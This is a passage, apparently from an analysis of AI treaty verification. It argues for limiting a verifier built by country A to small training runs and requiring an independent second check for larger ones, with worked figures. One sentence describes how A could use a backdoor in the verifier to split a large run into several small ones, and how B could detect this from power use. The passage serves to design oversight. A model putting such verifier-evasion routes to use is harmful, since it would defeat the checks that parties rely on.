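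Limiting the verifier's authority probably helps most. The treaty could let A's verifier clear only training runs below a certain size and require a second check, which A didn't build, for anything larger. If this reduced *V* from 1 to 0.8 and *L* from 20 to 2, the highest acceptable *q* would rise from 5.3% to 31%. If it also cut *G* to a tenth, a penalty that had required a *d* of 10% would require only 1.1%. The second check could be slow and expensive, since few runs would need it. But A could use a backdoor to pass off one large run as several small ones, so B would have to measure the size of each run without the verifier's help, perhaps from the data centre's power use.
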